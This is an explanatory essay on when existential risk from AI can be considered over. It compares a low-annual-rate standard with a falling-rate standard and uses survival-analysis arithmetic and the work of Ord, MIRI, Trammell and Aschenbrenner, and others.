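# When existential risk from AI counts as over: a low annual rate or a rate that keeps falling

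## Two meanings of "the danger is over"

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or do equally permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Many researchers who worry about this risk think it is temporary. They believe the world is entering a dangerous period in which people build machines more capable than themselves before they know how to control them. If humanity gets through that period, they think the acute danger will be over. Governments and AI companies could then drop any emergency measures they had taken, such as a halt on building more powerful systems.

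Someone who says the danger is over may mean that the chance of catastrophe in any one year has become low, or that this chance is falling towards zero fast enough to limit the total risk over the whole future. People rarely specify which they mean, and a world can be safe in one sense while badly exposed in the other.

### Four terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, so humanity would have no second chance after one. This definition follows *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), which counts as existential any risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers would qualify, and so would a permanent dystopia. A new dark age, however terrible, would not qualify if people could one day recover from it.

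The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Human mortality is a familiar example. In a rich country, a child who reaches ten has roughly a one in ten thousand chance of dying within a year, while for someone who reaches ninety the chance is well above one in ten. Each figure applies only to people still alive at the start of that year. A hazard rate can also rise or fall over time. Human mortality falls steeply after the first year of life, stays very low through childhood and then climbs for decades.

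Total risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens within a stated period, or ever. The ten-year-old's hazard rate is tiny, but the child's total risk of death over all time is 100 per cent. Published estimates of existential risk are mostly totals for a century. Ord, for instance, puts the risk from all causes at about one in six for the present century and about one in a hundred for the twentieth. If the risk were spread evenly, one in six per century would be a little under one in five hundred per year, but nobody has a strong reason to think it is.

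The acute risk period is the stretch of time in which the existential hazard from AI is unusually high, so a hazard that stays equally high forever has no acute period. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that if extinction risk in general is high now and stays high indefinitely, humanity should not expect a very long future, and much of the case for protecting that future no longer holds.

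### The low-rate standard and the falling-rate standard

Under the low-rate standard, the acute risk period ends once the hazard rate drops below some small value. After that, the rate may drift or stay constant forever, as long as it remains below that value.

Under the falling-rate standard, the period ends only if the hazard rate is set to keep falling fast enough that the yearly hazards have a finite sum over all future time. A rate that levels off above zero fails this standard, however low it is, because even a very small constant risk makes catastrophe practically certain eventually.

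Two hypothetical worlds, Plateau and Slope, both start with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. In Plateau, the chance falls to one in a hundred thousand within twenty years and then stays there forever. In Slope, it halves every fifty years, forever.

If the low-rate standard requires a yearly risk below one in ten thousand, Plateau meets it within twenty years, while Slope takes more than a century and a half. In year twenty, the yearly risk in Slope is about 75 times as high as in Plateau, so an observer would be right to prefer living in Plateau. That remains true for about three hundred years, until the curves cross.

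After the crossing, Slope has the lower yearly risk. Its yearly risks shrink so quickly that the total chance of catastrophe, counted from the first year and over all future time, is about 7 per cent. In Plateau the small yearly risk keeps accumulating, and after roughly seventy thousand years catastrophe is more likely than not to have happened. That is about a third of the age Ord gives for our species, and he expects the Earth to remain habitable for about a billion years. Slope therefore meets the falling-rate standard from the start and the low-rate standard after a century and a half. Plateau meets only the low-rate standard, which it reaches early.

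There is a limiting case in which the two standards agree. Suppose the whole danger lies in one event, the arrival of the first machine far more intelligent than people, and suppose that this event goes well and that nothing of the kind can ever threaten humanity again. The curve is high up to that moment, then drops straight to zero and stays there. The rate is now below any value one might choose, and the yearly risks from then on add up to nothing, so both standards are satisfied at once. (This covers the hazard from AI only. Asteroids and engineered pandemics would be as dangerous as before, except in so far as the new machine helped against them.)

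An influential picture of how AI will go is close to this case. MacAskill associates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their view, a first superintelligence could improve itself until it outmatched all of humanity combined, and its goals would then settle the future for good, whether or not people had managed to align them with human values. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence is "probably the last challenge we will ever face". On this view, the distinction between a low rate and a falling one matters little. It becomes important if some of the danger outlasts the first successful alignment, as we should expect if part of the risk continues for as long as the world remains in a certain condition, rather than arising only once during a single transition.

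### Where the ideas come from

The idea that humanity is passing through a dangerous phase is older than the present concern about AI. Its best-known name, the "time of perils", comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined a progression that might occur on many planets: life evolves, intelligence appears, and science gives the intelligent species the means to save and to kill on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through" this time, while others perish. Sagan thought it would last a few centuries, and estimated that a visitor arriving on Earth at a random point in its history would have less than one chance in ten million of landing in it.

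The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view for three decades, as statements collected by MacAskill show. In 1984 Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that if people acted wisely humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period. He repeated the claim more strongly in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union. MacAskill notes that Parfit's written work asserts the idea without arguing for it. In the talk, Parfit did support it by saying that a species that has spread to other planets is harder to wipe out.

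Sagan and Parfit did not need to specify what happens to the hazard rate after the perilous centuries. Later writers have described it in different ways. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) takes the time of perils hypothesis to be that existential risk stays high for several centuries and then, if humanity survives, drops to a low level. In his model that level is constant, as in Plateau. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false, and he shows how much depends on how low the constant is. The researcher Carl Shulman instead thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe "approaches zero within a few centuries if civilization survives", in a comment reproduced in the *Time of perils* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Two people could thus agree that we live in a time of perils but disagree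 about whether humanity's long-run survival is likely once it ends.

Ord comes closest to addressing the question directly. He calls the dangerous era the Precipice and dates its start to the first atomic test. He argues that it cannot last more than a few centuries, because a species that runs a risk of one in six per century will soon either reduce the risk or destroy itself. He calls the present level of risk "unsustainable". The goal, in his view, is existential security, a place where existential risk "is low and stays low".

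The rest of Ord's discussion supports the falling-rate standard, though that phrase alone could express the low-rate one. He thinks zero risk is impossible, and asks humanity to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it over later centuries, so that the total over the whole future stays small. He compares this to a strict budget of risk, a nonrenewable resource that each generation must use sparingly.

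In *What is existential security?*, Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2020), set out what this requires. On his reading, the yearly risk must either trend downwards indefinitely or be extremely low and roughly stable. In the first case, occasional rises are fine as long as the average keeps falling. Aird recognised that even a very low stable risk can practically guarantee catastrophe given enough time, and he allowed the second option only because the time available may be limited. In his example, if an insurmountable limit such as the death of the last stars lies a trillion years off, and the yearly risk stays at one in a hundred trillion until then, the total risk is about 1 per cent.

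Aird's example could give false comfort to someone who wants to declare the danger over at a low, flat rate. The flat rate in Plateau, one in a hundred thousand per year, sounds very safe, but it is a billion times the rate in Aird's example. The rate Aird calls extremely low is far below what an official or a forecaster would ordinarily mean by "low". In practice, then, Ord's existential security is much closer to the falling-rate standard, except in worlds where the rate is so low that the universe ends before the risk has added up. But the EA Forum wiki defines existential security as "a stable state of negligible existential risk", and a reader who met the term there could reasonably conclude that a flat curve is the goal.

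"Acute risk period" has a separate origin, in strategy writing about AI. An early use is in a December 2017 fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to gather knowledge and improve its judgment, so that it could work out what such a future looks like and avoid locking in a mistaken idea of it. The stable period would require "a preceding end to the acute risk period", because people who make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure are likely to make catastrophic mistakes. MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would take some risk-mitigating technology, most likely developed with the help of a limited and carefully aligned AI system. A later post, *Two clarifications about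 "Strategic Background"*, explains that some readers had mistaken this sequence for MIRI's own plan. MIRI had meant to describe what would probably have happened in the world if things turned out well.

The post gives no threshold or curve, but the purpose of the stable period suggests that MIRI's usage is closer to the low-rate standard. The period has to last until people have learned what they need to know, so the yearly risk must stay low for some decades or perhaps centuries, but it need not already be falling for good. MIRI leaves the permanent solution to the wiser people who come later. Ord's existential security requires more, since it includes lasting safeguards against future risks as well as an escape from the immediate ones. Someone who treats the two expressions as synonyms will mistake the end of the emergency for lasting safety.

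### Lifting emergency measures

The choice of standard affects decisions about when to end exceptional restrictions on AI. MIRI now seeks such restrictions. It wants an international agreement among major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's state of knowledge has changed, and it still speaks of "ending the acute risk period" (MIRI, 2024). Suppose governments sign such an agreement and, some years later, ask an official whether they can lift it.

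On the low-rate standard, the official needs an estimate of the yearly risk and a figure to compare it with. But the halt itself may be keeping the estimate low, just as a drug can keep a patient's temperature normal before the patient has recovered. The relevant rate is therefore the one that would hold after the halt ends, which nobody can observe while the halt is in force.

On the falling-rate standard, the official must also explain which institutions, technologies or habits will keep pushing the risk down, and whether they would survive the end of the emergency. This case is much harder to make because it concerns centuries that no one now alive will see. An official who insisted on proof might keep the halt in place indefinitely, depriving people of large benefits from the technology.

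Either standard can lead to a serious mistake if an official uses it alone. In Plateau, an official who looks only at the rate will announce in year twenty that the danger is over. If governments respond by closing the institutions that might have lowered the risk further, they make a temporary pause in the decline permanent. In Slope, an official who looks only at the trend could correctly conclude that the risk will keep falling and lift the measures in the same year, while people still faced a yearly chance of catastrophe of about one in 1,300.

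## Turning a yearly rate into the chance of lasting survival

Anyone who knew the chance of an AI catastrophe in each future year could use simple arithmetic to find the chance that humanity never suffers one. The method comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long people, machines and other things last. It applies to anything that either survives or does not, provided failure is permanent, as Eubanks (2008) points out in *Survival Strategies*, a paper on what it would take for computer data, a species or a civilisation to last for ever. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so the method applies to it.

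### The survival formula

Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent. The probability that humanity survives the first year is 0.99, and the probability that it survives the first two is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. For a century, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the yearly chance changes over time, the probability of lasting survival is still found by multiplying together the chances of surviving each year, given that humanity has survived all the earlier ones.

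A year is an arbitrary unit, and long products are hard to work with, so mathematicians cut time into very short steps. During a step of length dt, with the hazard rate at h, the chance of catastrophe is h × dt, and the probability of survival shrinks by that fraction of itself. The result of many such tiny steps depends only on what the fractions add up to. Their sum is the cumulative hazard, H(t), which is the area under the graph of the hazard rate between now and time t. The probability of surviving to time t is then

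S(t) = e^(−H(t)),

where e is about 2.718. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, uses the same formula to study why things that have already lasted a long time often go on to last longer still. A cumulative hazard of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival, a cumulative hazard of 1 leaves 37 per cent, and a cumulative hazard of 10 leaves about one chance in 22,000. When risks are small, the yearly chance and the hazard rate are almost the same number. A yearly chance of 1 per cent corresponds to a rate of about 1.005 per cent.

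The cumulative hazard is not a probability, so it can exceed one. People often add up yearly chances and mistake the sum for the chance of catastrophe. Many of the worked examples concern nuclear weapons, although Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a full nuclear war would not be an existential catastrophe. Scouras discusses the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that terrorists had a 20 per cent chance each year of carrying out a nuclear attack on an American or European city. Over ten years the yearly chances add up to 200 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. If the yearly chance stays the same, the correct figure is about 90 per cent, because the chance of ten years in a row without an attack is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. The error is small when the sum is small, so yearly chances that add up to 5 per cent give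 a true chance of about 4.9 per cent.

Since a hazard rate is never negative, the cumulative hazard never falls. If it levels off at a finite number H, humanity's chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−H). If it grows without limit, that chance is zero. Ord notes that survival analysis textbooks usually exclude the finite case by defining a hazard rate so that everything eventually fails.

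*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper about whether faster technological progress makes humanity more or less safe, states the same condition: catastrophe is avoidable only if, roughly, the world is "on track eventually to grow ever safer". The rate need not fall every year. If one dangerous crisis occurs each century and every crisis carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, catastrophe is almost certain eventually. If the first crisis carries a 1 per cent chance and each later one carries half the chance of the one before, all of them together carry a chance of about 2 per cent, even though the hazard rate jumps whenever a new crisis begins.

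The survival formula allows the risk in one year to depend on what happened in earlier years. Some people object that the arithmetic treats history as a series of coin flips, in which one flip doesn't affect the next. The political scientist Joseph Nye makes this objection in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), an article for the Australian security-policy site The Strategist. Nye argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He is right about history, but the formula's factor for 1963 is the chance of getting through 1963 given that the world got through 1962, so it can include the effect of whatever Kennedy and Khrushchev learned from the crisis. His objection does apply to people who assume that the rate is constant.

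### A constant rate

If the hazard rate stays at h forever, the cumulative hazard after t years is h × t, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−ht). The chances at three constant rates are as follows.

| Yearly rate | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

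The same figures recur along the diagonals because only the product of rate and time matters. Cutting a constant rate by a factor of ten gives humanity the same chance of surviving ten times as long, but no finite number of such cuts makes lasting survival possible.

The table also shows why a probability of catastrophe needs a time period. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on nuclear deterrence, Hellman refuses to use the phrase "the probability of nuclear war" without one because it would make no sense. The Stern Review, a 2007 report on climate change, assumed a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year in its modelling. That comes to 9.5 per cent over a century, the figure given in *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a post on the EA Forum. Over ten thousand years, roughly the time since people began to farm, humanity's chance of surviving at that rate would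 be less than 1 in 20,000.

A constant rate also means that past survival doesn't improve the chance of future survival. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, and if it does, its chance of surviving the next thousand is still 37 per cent. Statisticians call this property memorylessness. Radioactive atoms have it too, and a constant hazard likewise has a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of survival to fall to one half. The half-life is 69 years at 1 per cent a year and about 6,900 years at 0.01 per cent.

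A half-life can mislead anyone who wants high confidence, because the period of near-certain survival is far shorter. Ord (2025) calculates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that, with a constant hazard rate, the time one can last with 90 per cent probability is about a seventh of the half-life, and with 99 per cent probability about a seventieth. In a world with a half-life of 6,900 years, the chance of survival therefore falls to 99 per cent after only a century. Ord derived these ratios to describe how AI agents fail at long tasks. He has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that those agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate, but the ratios hold for anything that does.

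A constant rate makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, but that can take a very long time, and some writers have been careless about how long. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Even a 99 per cent chance within ten years would have required a yearly chance of about 37 per cent. In The Strategist, Nye describes an argument, common among advocates of nuclear abolition, that a 1 per cent chance of war in forty years becomes 99 per cent after 8,000 years. The correct figure is about 87 per cent, and reaching 99 would take more than 18,000 years.

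### A rate that falls by a fixed proportion

Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year and falls continuously at 5 per cent a year. The rate never reaches zero, but the cumulative hazard over all time, which is the area under the rate's graph, is finite. For any exponential decline, it equals the starting rate divided by the rate of decline, which here is 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. Humanity's chance of lasting survival is therefore e^(−0.2), about 82 per cent.

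Half of the total hazard falls within the first 14 years and 99 per cent within the first 92. The longer humanity has survived, therefore, the better its chance of lasting survival, which is never true with a constant rate. A generation that reached year 20 could put that chance at 93 per cent, and one that reached year 50 at 98 per cent.

A finite cumulative hazard can still be large. If the same 1 per cent rate fell by only 1 per cent a year, the cumulative hazard would be 1 and the chance of lasting survival 37 per cent. If it fell by 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative hazard would be 10 and the chance of lasting survival one in 22,000. That world would technically meet the falling-rate standard, but its inhabitants would almost certainly not survive. Applying the standard therefore requires knowing how large the cumulative hazard is, as well as whether it is finite.

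*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) applied this reasoning to the Cold War, using a model that starts with a yearly probability of war and reduces it by some proportion each year. It shows that if this proportion is constant, the eventual probability of war stays below one, whatever the starting probability. The eventual probability goes to one if the yearly probability never falls, or if it keeps falling but by a proportion that itself shrinks at a constant rate.

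The case in which each proportional cut is smaller than the last is easy to overlook, because the risk still falls every year. Suppose governments cut a 1 per cent yearly risk of war by 20 per cent in the first year, 16 per cent in the second, 12.8 per cent in the third, and so on, with each percentage four-fifths of the one before. The yearly risk keeps falling but never drops below about 0.35 per cent. At that level, war becomes more likely than not within about two centuries. A government could truthfully report a lower risk every year, even though the remaining risk would eventually lead to a war that destroyed it.

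Avenhaus and colleagues calculated the trade-offs between the two inputs and stressed the importance of the reduction factor. If each year's risk is 98 per cent of the previous year's, the yearly risks add up to 50 times the first year's. At 99 per cent, they add up to 100 times the first year's. This difference of one percentage point, which few observers could measure, doubles the cumulative hazard.

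In a more hopeful example from Garwin, which Nye quotes with approval, the probability of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year, and each year people reduce it to 80 per cent of what it was the year before. The cumulative probability for all time is then 5 per cent. If a 1 per cent risk instead halves every year, it never reaches zero, but the total over the whole future is only 2 per cent (1 per cent plus a half plus a quarter and so on). The abolitionists' argument, as Nye presents it, is therefore wrong to claim that the odds must eventually turn against us because even halving the risk every year never brings it to zero.

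Eubanks expresses such totals as "years at risk". If a proportion b of the hazard remains from one year to the next, the whole infinite future carries as much risk as 1/(1−b) years at the first year's level. If b is 0.6, for example, surviving for ever is as likely as surviving two and a half years with no improvement. Garwin's b of 0.8 gives five years at risk. A rate that falls 5 per cent a year gives about 20, and Slope, the world whose hazard halves every fifty years, gives about 73.

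The cumulative hazard is the first year's hazard multiplied by the years at risk. This makes it easier to compare a world that is dangerous now but improving fast with one that is safer now but improving slowly. A world with a 1 per cent first-year risk and five years at risk has a better chance of lasting survival than one with a 0.1 per cent first-year risk and 73 years at risk. If the annual rate stays constant, the number of years at risk is infinite, however low the rate is.

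### A rate that falls more and more slowly

A hazard rate can fall towards zero and still leave no chance of lasting survival. Overlooking this is the most common error about falling rates. One example is a yearly rate of 1 per cent divided by (1 + t/10), where t is the number of years from now. This rate halves in the first ten years, and each later halving takes twice as long as the one before. It is about 0.09 per cent after a century and about one in ten million after a million years, but it falls too slowly to keep the probability of survival from tending to zero as well.

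The reason is that the yearly hazard only about halves each time the elapsed time doubles. Between years 2,000 and 4,000, for example, it is about half what it was between years 1,000 and 2,000, but the period is twice as long. Each doubling therefore adds about the same amount to the cumulative hazard, roughly 0.07. The exact cumulative hazard after t years is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of (1 + t/10), which grows without limit.

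But it grows very slowly. Humanity's chance of survival on this path is about 79 per cent after a century, 63 per cent after a thousand years and 50 per cent after ten thousand. It is still 32 per cent after a million years and about 16 per cent after a billion. Over the next few thousand years, this path is far better than a constant annual risk of 0.1 per cent, even though the chance of survival eventually falls to zero on both.

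*Existential Risk and Growth* contains an example in which the failure is easy to miss. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that the hazard rate is the product of two quantities. One represents safety measures, which improve with time so that by themselves they would cut the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². The other represents technology, which makes the world more dangerous in proportion to (1 + t) raised to some power k. They show that the cumulative hazard is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1. When k lies between 1 and 2, safety measures outpace the growth of danger and the hazard rate falls for ever towards zero, yet catastrophe is certain. Someone who saw safety winning the race every year would have no reason to suspect this. (Their economic model, in which richer societies buy more safety, is an attempt to explain why the decline might be fast enough.)

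Small changes near this boundary can greatly change the chance of lasting survival. Eubanks shows that lasting survival becomes possible if the yearly hazard falls in proportion to 1 over the year number raised to any power above 1, although the number of years at risk grows without limit as the power approaches 1. Raising (1 + t/10) to the power of 1.1 in the slowly falling rate above increases the chance of surviving a century from 79 to 81 per cent, and the chance of surviving over the whole future from zero to 37 per cent.

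A rate that falls like 1/t matters in practice because many lifespans seem to follow this pattern. *The Lindy effect* (2012), a blog post with the same title as Ord's paper, describes hazards that rise with age for people, stay constant for atoms, and fall in proportion to 1/t for technologies, so the longer a technology has been in use, the longer people can expect to keep using it.

Ord shows that such a curve can appear even if the actual hazard never falls. Suppose the true hazard rate is constant but unknown, and a forecaster thinks every value between zero and 1 per cent a year is equally likely. As the years pass without a catastrophe, the higher values become less credible, and the forecaster's estimate of the hazard falls. In the long run it falls in proportion to 1/t. Averaged over all the possible rates, the chance of survival is 63 per cent for a century, 10 per cent for a thousand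 years and 1 per cent for ten thousand.

Treating the average rate, 0.5 per cent, as known would give much worse figures, with less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Uncertainty raises the long-run chance of survival because that chance depends mostly on the possibility that the rate is very low. But the world in Ord's example has not become safer. If the forecaster's estimate falls only because of this uncertainty, that does not show that the danger itself is falling, and the chance of lasting survival is still zero.

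Doubt about whether the annual rate will fall fast enough for its sum over all years to be finite lowers the chance of lasting survival, but not to zero. A forecaster might give even odds to a constant rate of 0.01 per cent and to a rate that starts at 1 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. Lasting survival has no chance under the first and an 82 per cent chance under the second, so the forecaster should put the overall chance at about 41 per cent.

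### A falling rate that stops at a floor

A rate may also fall quickly at first and then stop. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year as before, but never drops below 0.01 per cent. It reaches that floor after 92 years. Until then, nothing distinguishes this world from one in which the rate keeps falling, and both have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving the first century. The chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 30 per cent with the floor and still about 82 per cent without it.

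| Path of the yearly rate | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | practically zero | 0 |
| 1%, falling 5% a year | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% divided by (1 + t/10) | 79% | 63% | 50% | 32% | 0 |
| 1%, falling 5% a year to a floor of 0.01% | 82% | 75% | 30% | practically zero | 0 |

The constant rate of 0.01 per cent gives a high chance of survival in the early columns. For about the first 2,000 years, a world that somehow began at that rate and stayed there would be more likely to have survived than a world that began at 1 per cent and whose rate fell by 5 per cent a year. After that, the improving world would be more likely to have survived.

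The yearly rates cross much sooner, in year 92. After that, each new year is safer in the improving world, but its cumulative hazard is already almost 0.2, compared with less than 0.01 in the constant world. The cumulative hazards take about another 1,900 years to become equal. Someone who has survived to year 100 in either world should therefore prefer to be in the improving one from then on. At the outset, however, someone thinking only of the next thousand years should prefer the constant world, and the improving world becomes the better choice only for someone looking more than about 2,000 years ahead.

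A floor under the yearly risk need not come from AI. Eubanks considers making one more independent backup copy every year, which by itself gives the original a real chance of lasting forever. But if something such as a giant comet strike has a constant yearly chance of destroying all the copies together, the chance of survival still falls to zero over time. Lasting survival would require eliminating every constant chance of total destruction or making it decline.

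Natural catastrophes probably set a floor of this kind on humanity's annual risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural extinction rate is below one in 870,000 per year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have lasted. If the rate stayed at that upper limit, humanity would have about a 32 per cent chance of surviving for another million years and practically none of surviving for a billion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore count only human-caused catastrophes. In their model, "surviving" means lasting until a natural catastrophe ends human history, and they ignore the possibility that technology will also make natural catastrophes less likely.

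The same restriction is useful for AI, but a floor in the AI hazard must then be compared with the natural hazard. If the AI hazard stopped falling at one in ten million per year, it would reduce humanity's chance of surviving a million years by about a tenth, whatever that chance would otherwise have been. At the 0.01 per cent floor, AI would be at least 87 times as dangerous as nature, and humanity would have less than a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 7,000 years.

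## Deciding how low is low enough

The low-rate standard requires a hazard rate below some small value, but it is incomplete until someone chooses a horizon of T years and a tolerable total risk R, the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe within those years. Whether a given rate is low enough depends on both. At a constant 0.01 per cent a year, for example, humanity would very probably survive a century but probably not ten thousand years.

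### The permitted rate

At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT), and this has to be at least 1 − R. Solving for h gives the highest rate permitted:

h = −ln(1 − R) / T,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a tolerable total of 10 per cent, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105. Over a thousand years, that permits a yearly risk of about 1 in 9,500, close to the chance that a ten-year-old in a rich country will die within the year. Over a million years it permits 1 in 9.5 million, and over a billion years 1 in 9.5 billion.

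| Horizon | Total risk of 1% | Total risk of 10% | Total risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 9,950 a year | 1 in 950 | 1 in 144 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 99,500 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1,440 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 99.5 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 99.5 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| No limit | no constant rate | no constant rate | no constant rate |

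The permitted annual rate usually depends much more on the time horizon than on the total risk someone will accept. Accepting a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 10 per cent raises the permitted rate less than sevenfold, and accepting 99 per cent raises it only about 44-fold. Extending the horizon from a thousand years to a billion divides the permitted rate by a million. If two people disagree strongly about whether a given rate is low, they are probably using different horizons.

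The tolerable total has to cover every cause of catastrophe, unless one sets a separate total for AI. Hazards from different causes add up, so someone who allows a 10 per cent risk over a thousand years and gives AI a third of that can accept a yearly AI risk of about 1 in 28,000. The formula works in any unit of time, so it also applies to a monthly cap on an AI company's risk.

If the rate changes over time, the cumulative hazard up to year T must stay below −ln(1 − R). A world can therefore start well above the permitted constant rate if its rate falls quickly enough. Slope, the world whose hazard halves every fifty years, starts at one in a thousand a year. At a constant rate, that would reach a 10 per cent total in about a century, but because the rate falls, Slope stays within 10 per cent over any horizon. If the tolerable total is 5 per cent, however, Slope exceeds it in about ninety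 years, while Plateau stays within it for several thousand years. Supporters of the falling-rate standard therefore still have to choose a tolerable total, even if they don't set a horizon.

The horizon also has to be a fixed date. Suppose the government of each century allows a 10 per cent risk for that century. Every government meets its own target, but the chance of surviving ten centuries is 35 per cent, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 0.5 per cent. Ord's risk budget avoids this problem because it covers the entire future and nobody can renew it.

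### How much risk to accept in total

Mathematics cannot settle how much total risk is tolerable. Ord sets no threshold. In the passages MichaelA quotes, he describes the aim as reducing total existential risk "by as many percentage points as possible". He calculates that if humanity brought existential risk down to 1 per cent per century and kept it there, it would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has survived so far. If the risk instead started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a 90.5 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. That is a total risk of 9.5 per cent, close to the 10 per cent used above.

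Someone who expects large benefits from advanced AI may accept some risk to obtain them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an EA Forum post about when to deploy AI as capable as people, finds that risks of a few per cent could easily turn out to be "a rational gamble for humanity". Its author calls any such estimate very speculative, and worries that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. Humanity takes this kind of gamble only once, so a 3 per cent risk leaves a 97 per cent chance of survival. If the same risk recurred every century, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be 74 per cent.

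### Two rates for comparison

The Stern Review assumes an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. That is almost exactly the highest annual rate that would keep the total risk over a hundred years to 10 per cent, but it is more than nine times too high to do so over a thousand years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another EA Forum post, calculates that Stern's rate would give humanity a 99.3 per cent chance of going extinct within 5,000 years. Its author finds the implied risk for one century reasonably plausible but the risks over thousands of years much too high.

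The same post reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern exaggerated the rate by at least a factor of ten. A rate ten times lower, 0.01 per cent a year, would just pass the thousand-year test. Someone who found the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival under each. That gives about an 18 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand years, nearly all of it from the possibility that Ng is right. Stern's figure is an assumption in an economic model, so it is useful as a familiar reference point but is not evidence of how dangerous the world is.

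Scientists have better evidence about natural extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have already survived to estimate how high the natural rate could be. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and at any constant rate above 1 in 870,000 a year it would have had less than a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long. They therefore think the natural rate is probably below that figure. A more cautious calculation uses only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* and rules out a rate only if it gives that record less than a one-in-a-million chance. This produces a much firmer bound of about 1 in 14,000 a year.

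One objection is that the bounds may be biased, because only a species that has survived can study its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species might take to become capable of science. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bias could be severe if the step always took a fixed and very long time, but they consider this implausible. They also found the bounds consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and with the frequency of mass extinctions.

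An annual rate of 1 in 870,000 is about nine times lower than the rate permitted for a 10 per cent risk over ten thousand years, and about eleven times higher than the rate permitted over a million. If the true natural rate were that high, natural risks alone would reach a 10 per cent total in about 92,000 years. The true rate may well be much lower, but showing by the same method that it is below 1 in 9.5 million would require a survival record of about 22 million years, and showing that it is below 1 in 9.5 billion would require a record longer than the age of the universe. The method cannot put any limit on the AI hazard, because our ancestors never faced it.

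### Why nobody can demand zero

Asteroids and supervolcanoes keep the overall hazard rate above some minimum, however safe AI becomes. If the falling-rate standard covered all causes, no world with such a minimum could meet it, and a government that followed it would have to keep its emergency measures on AI forever because of these natural hazards. Ord warns that trying to reduce the risk to zero might well be counterproductive.

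Defenders of the falling-rate standard can reply that it should cover only human-made risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model does. This suits decisions about AI, since a halt on AI development does not make a supervolcano less likely to erupt. But it requires separating natural from human-made catastrophes, and some cases are borderline. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a naturally emerging disease that modern technology helps to spread.

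Defenders can also keep all the causes and choose a finite horizon, as MichaelA did with the death of the last stars. But every rate considered here adds up to a finite total over a finite period, so a low enough constant rate can then meet the falling-rate standard. That standard becomes the same limit on cumulative hazard as the low-rate standard, and the disagreement is then about which horizon to choose.

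### How far ahead to look

The shortest horizon with a serious moral argument behind it is the remaining lifetime of people now alive, or roughly a century. Some philosophers hold that we owe safety to people who exist or will exist anyway, and that failing to create someone wrongs nobody. Someone who takes this view and tolerates a 10 per cent total risk over the century could accept a constant risk of 1 in 950 a year.

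The same view can also raise the total risk that is tolerable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only existing people and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People now alive might gain a great deal from a technology that could extend their lives, since they will die without one. In Bostrom's models, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. But this view ignores any catastrophe that happens after everyone now alive has died, so anyone who gives weight to future generations will find its time horizon far too short.

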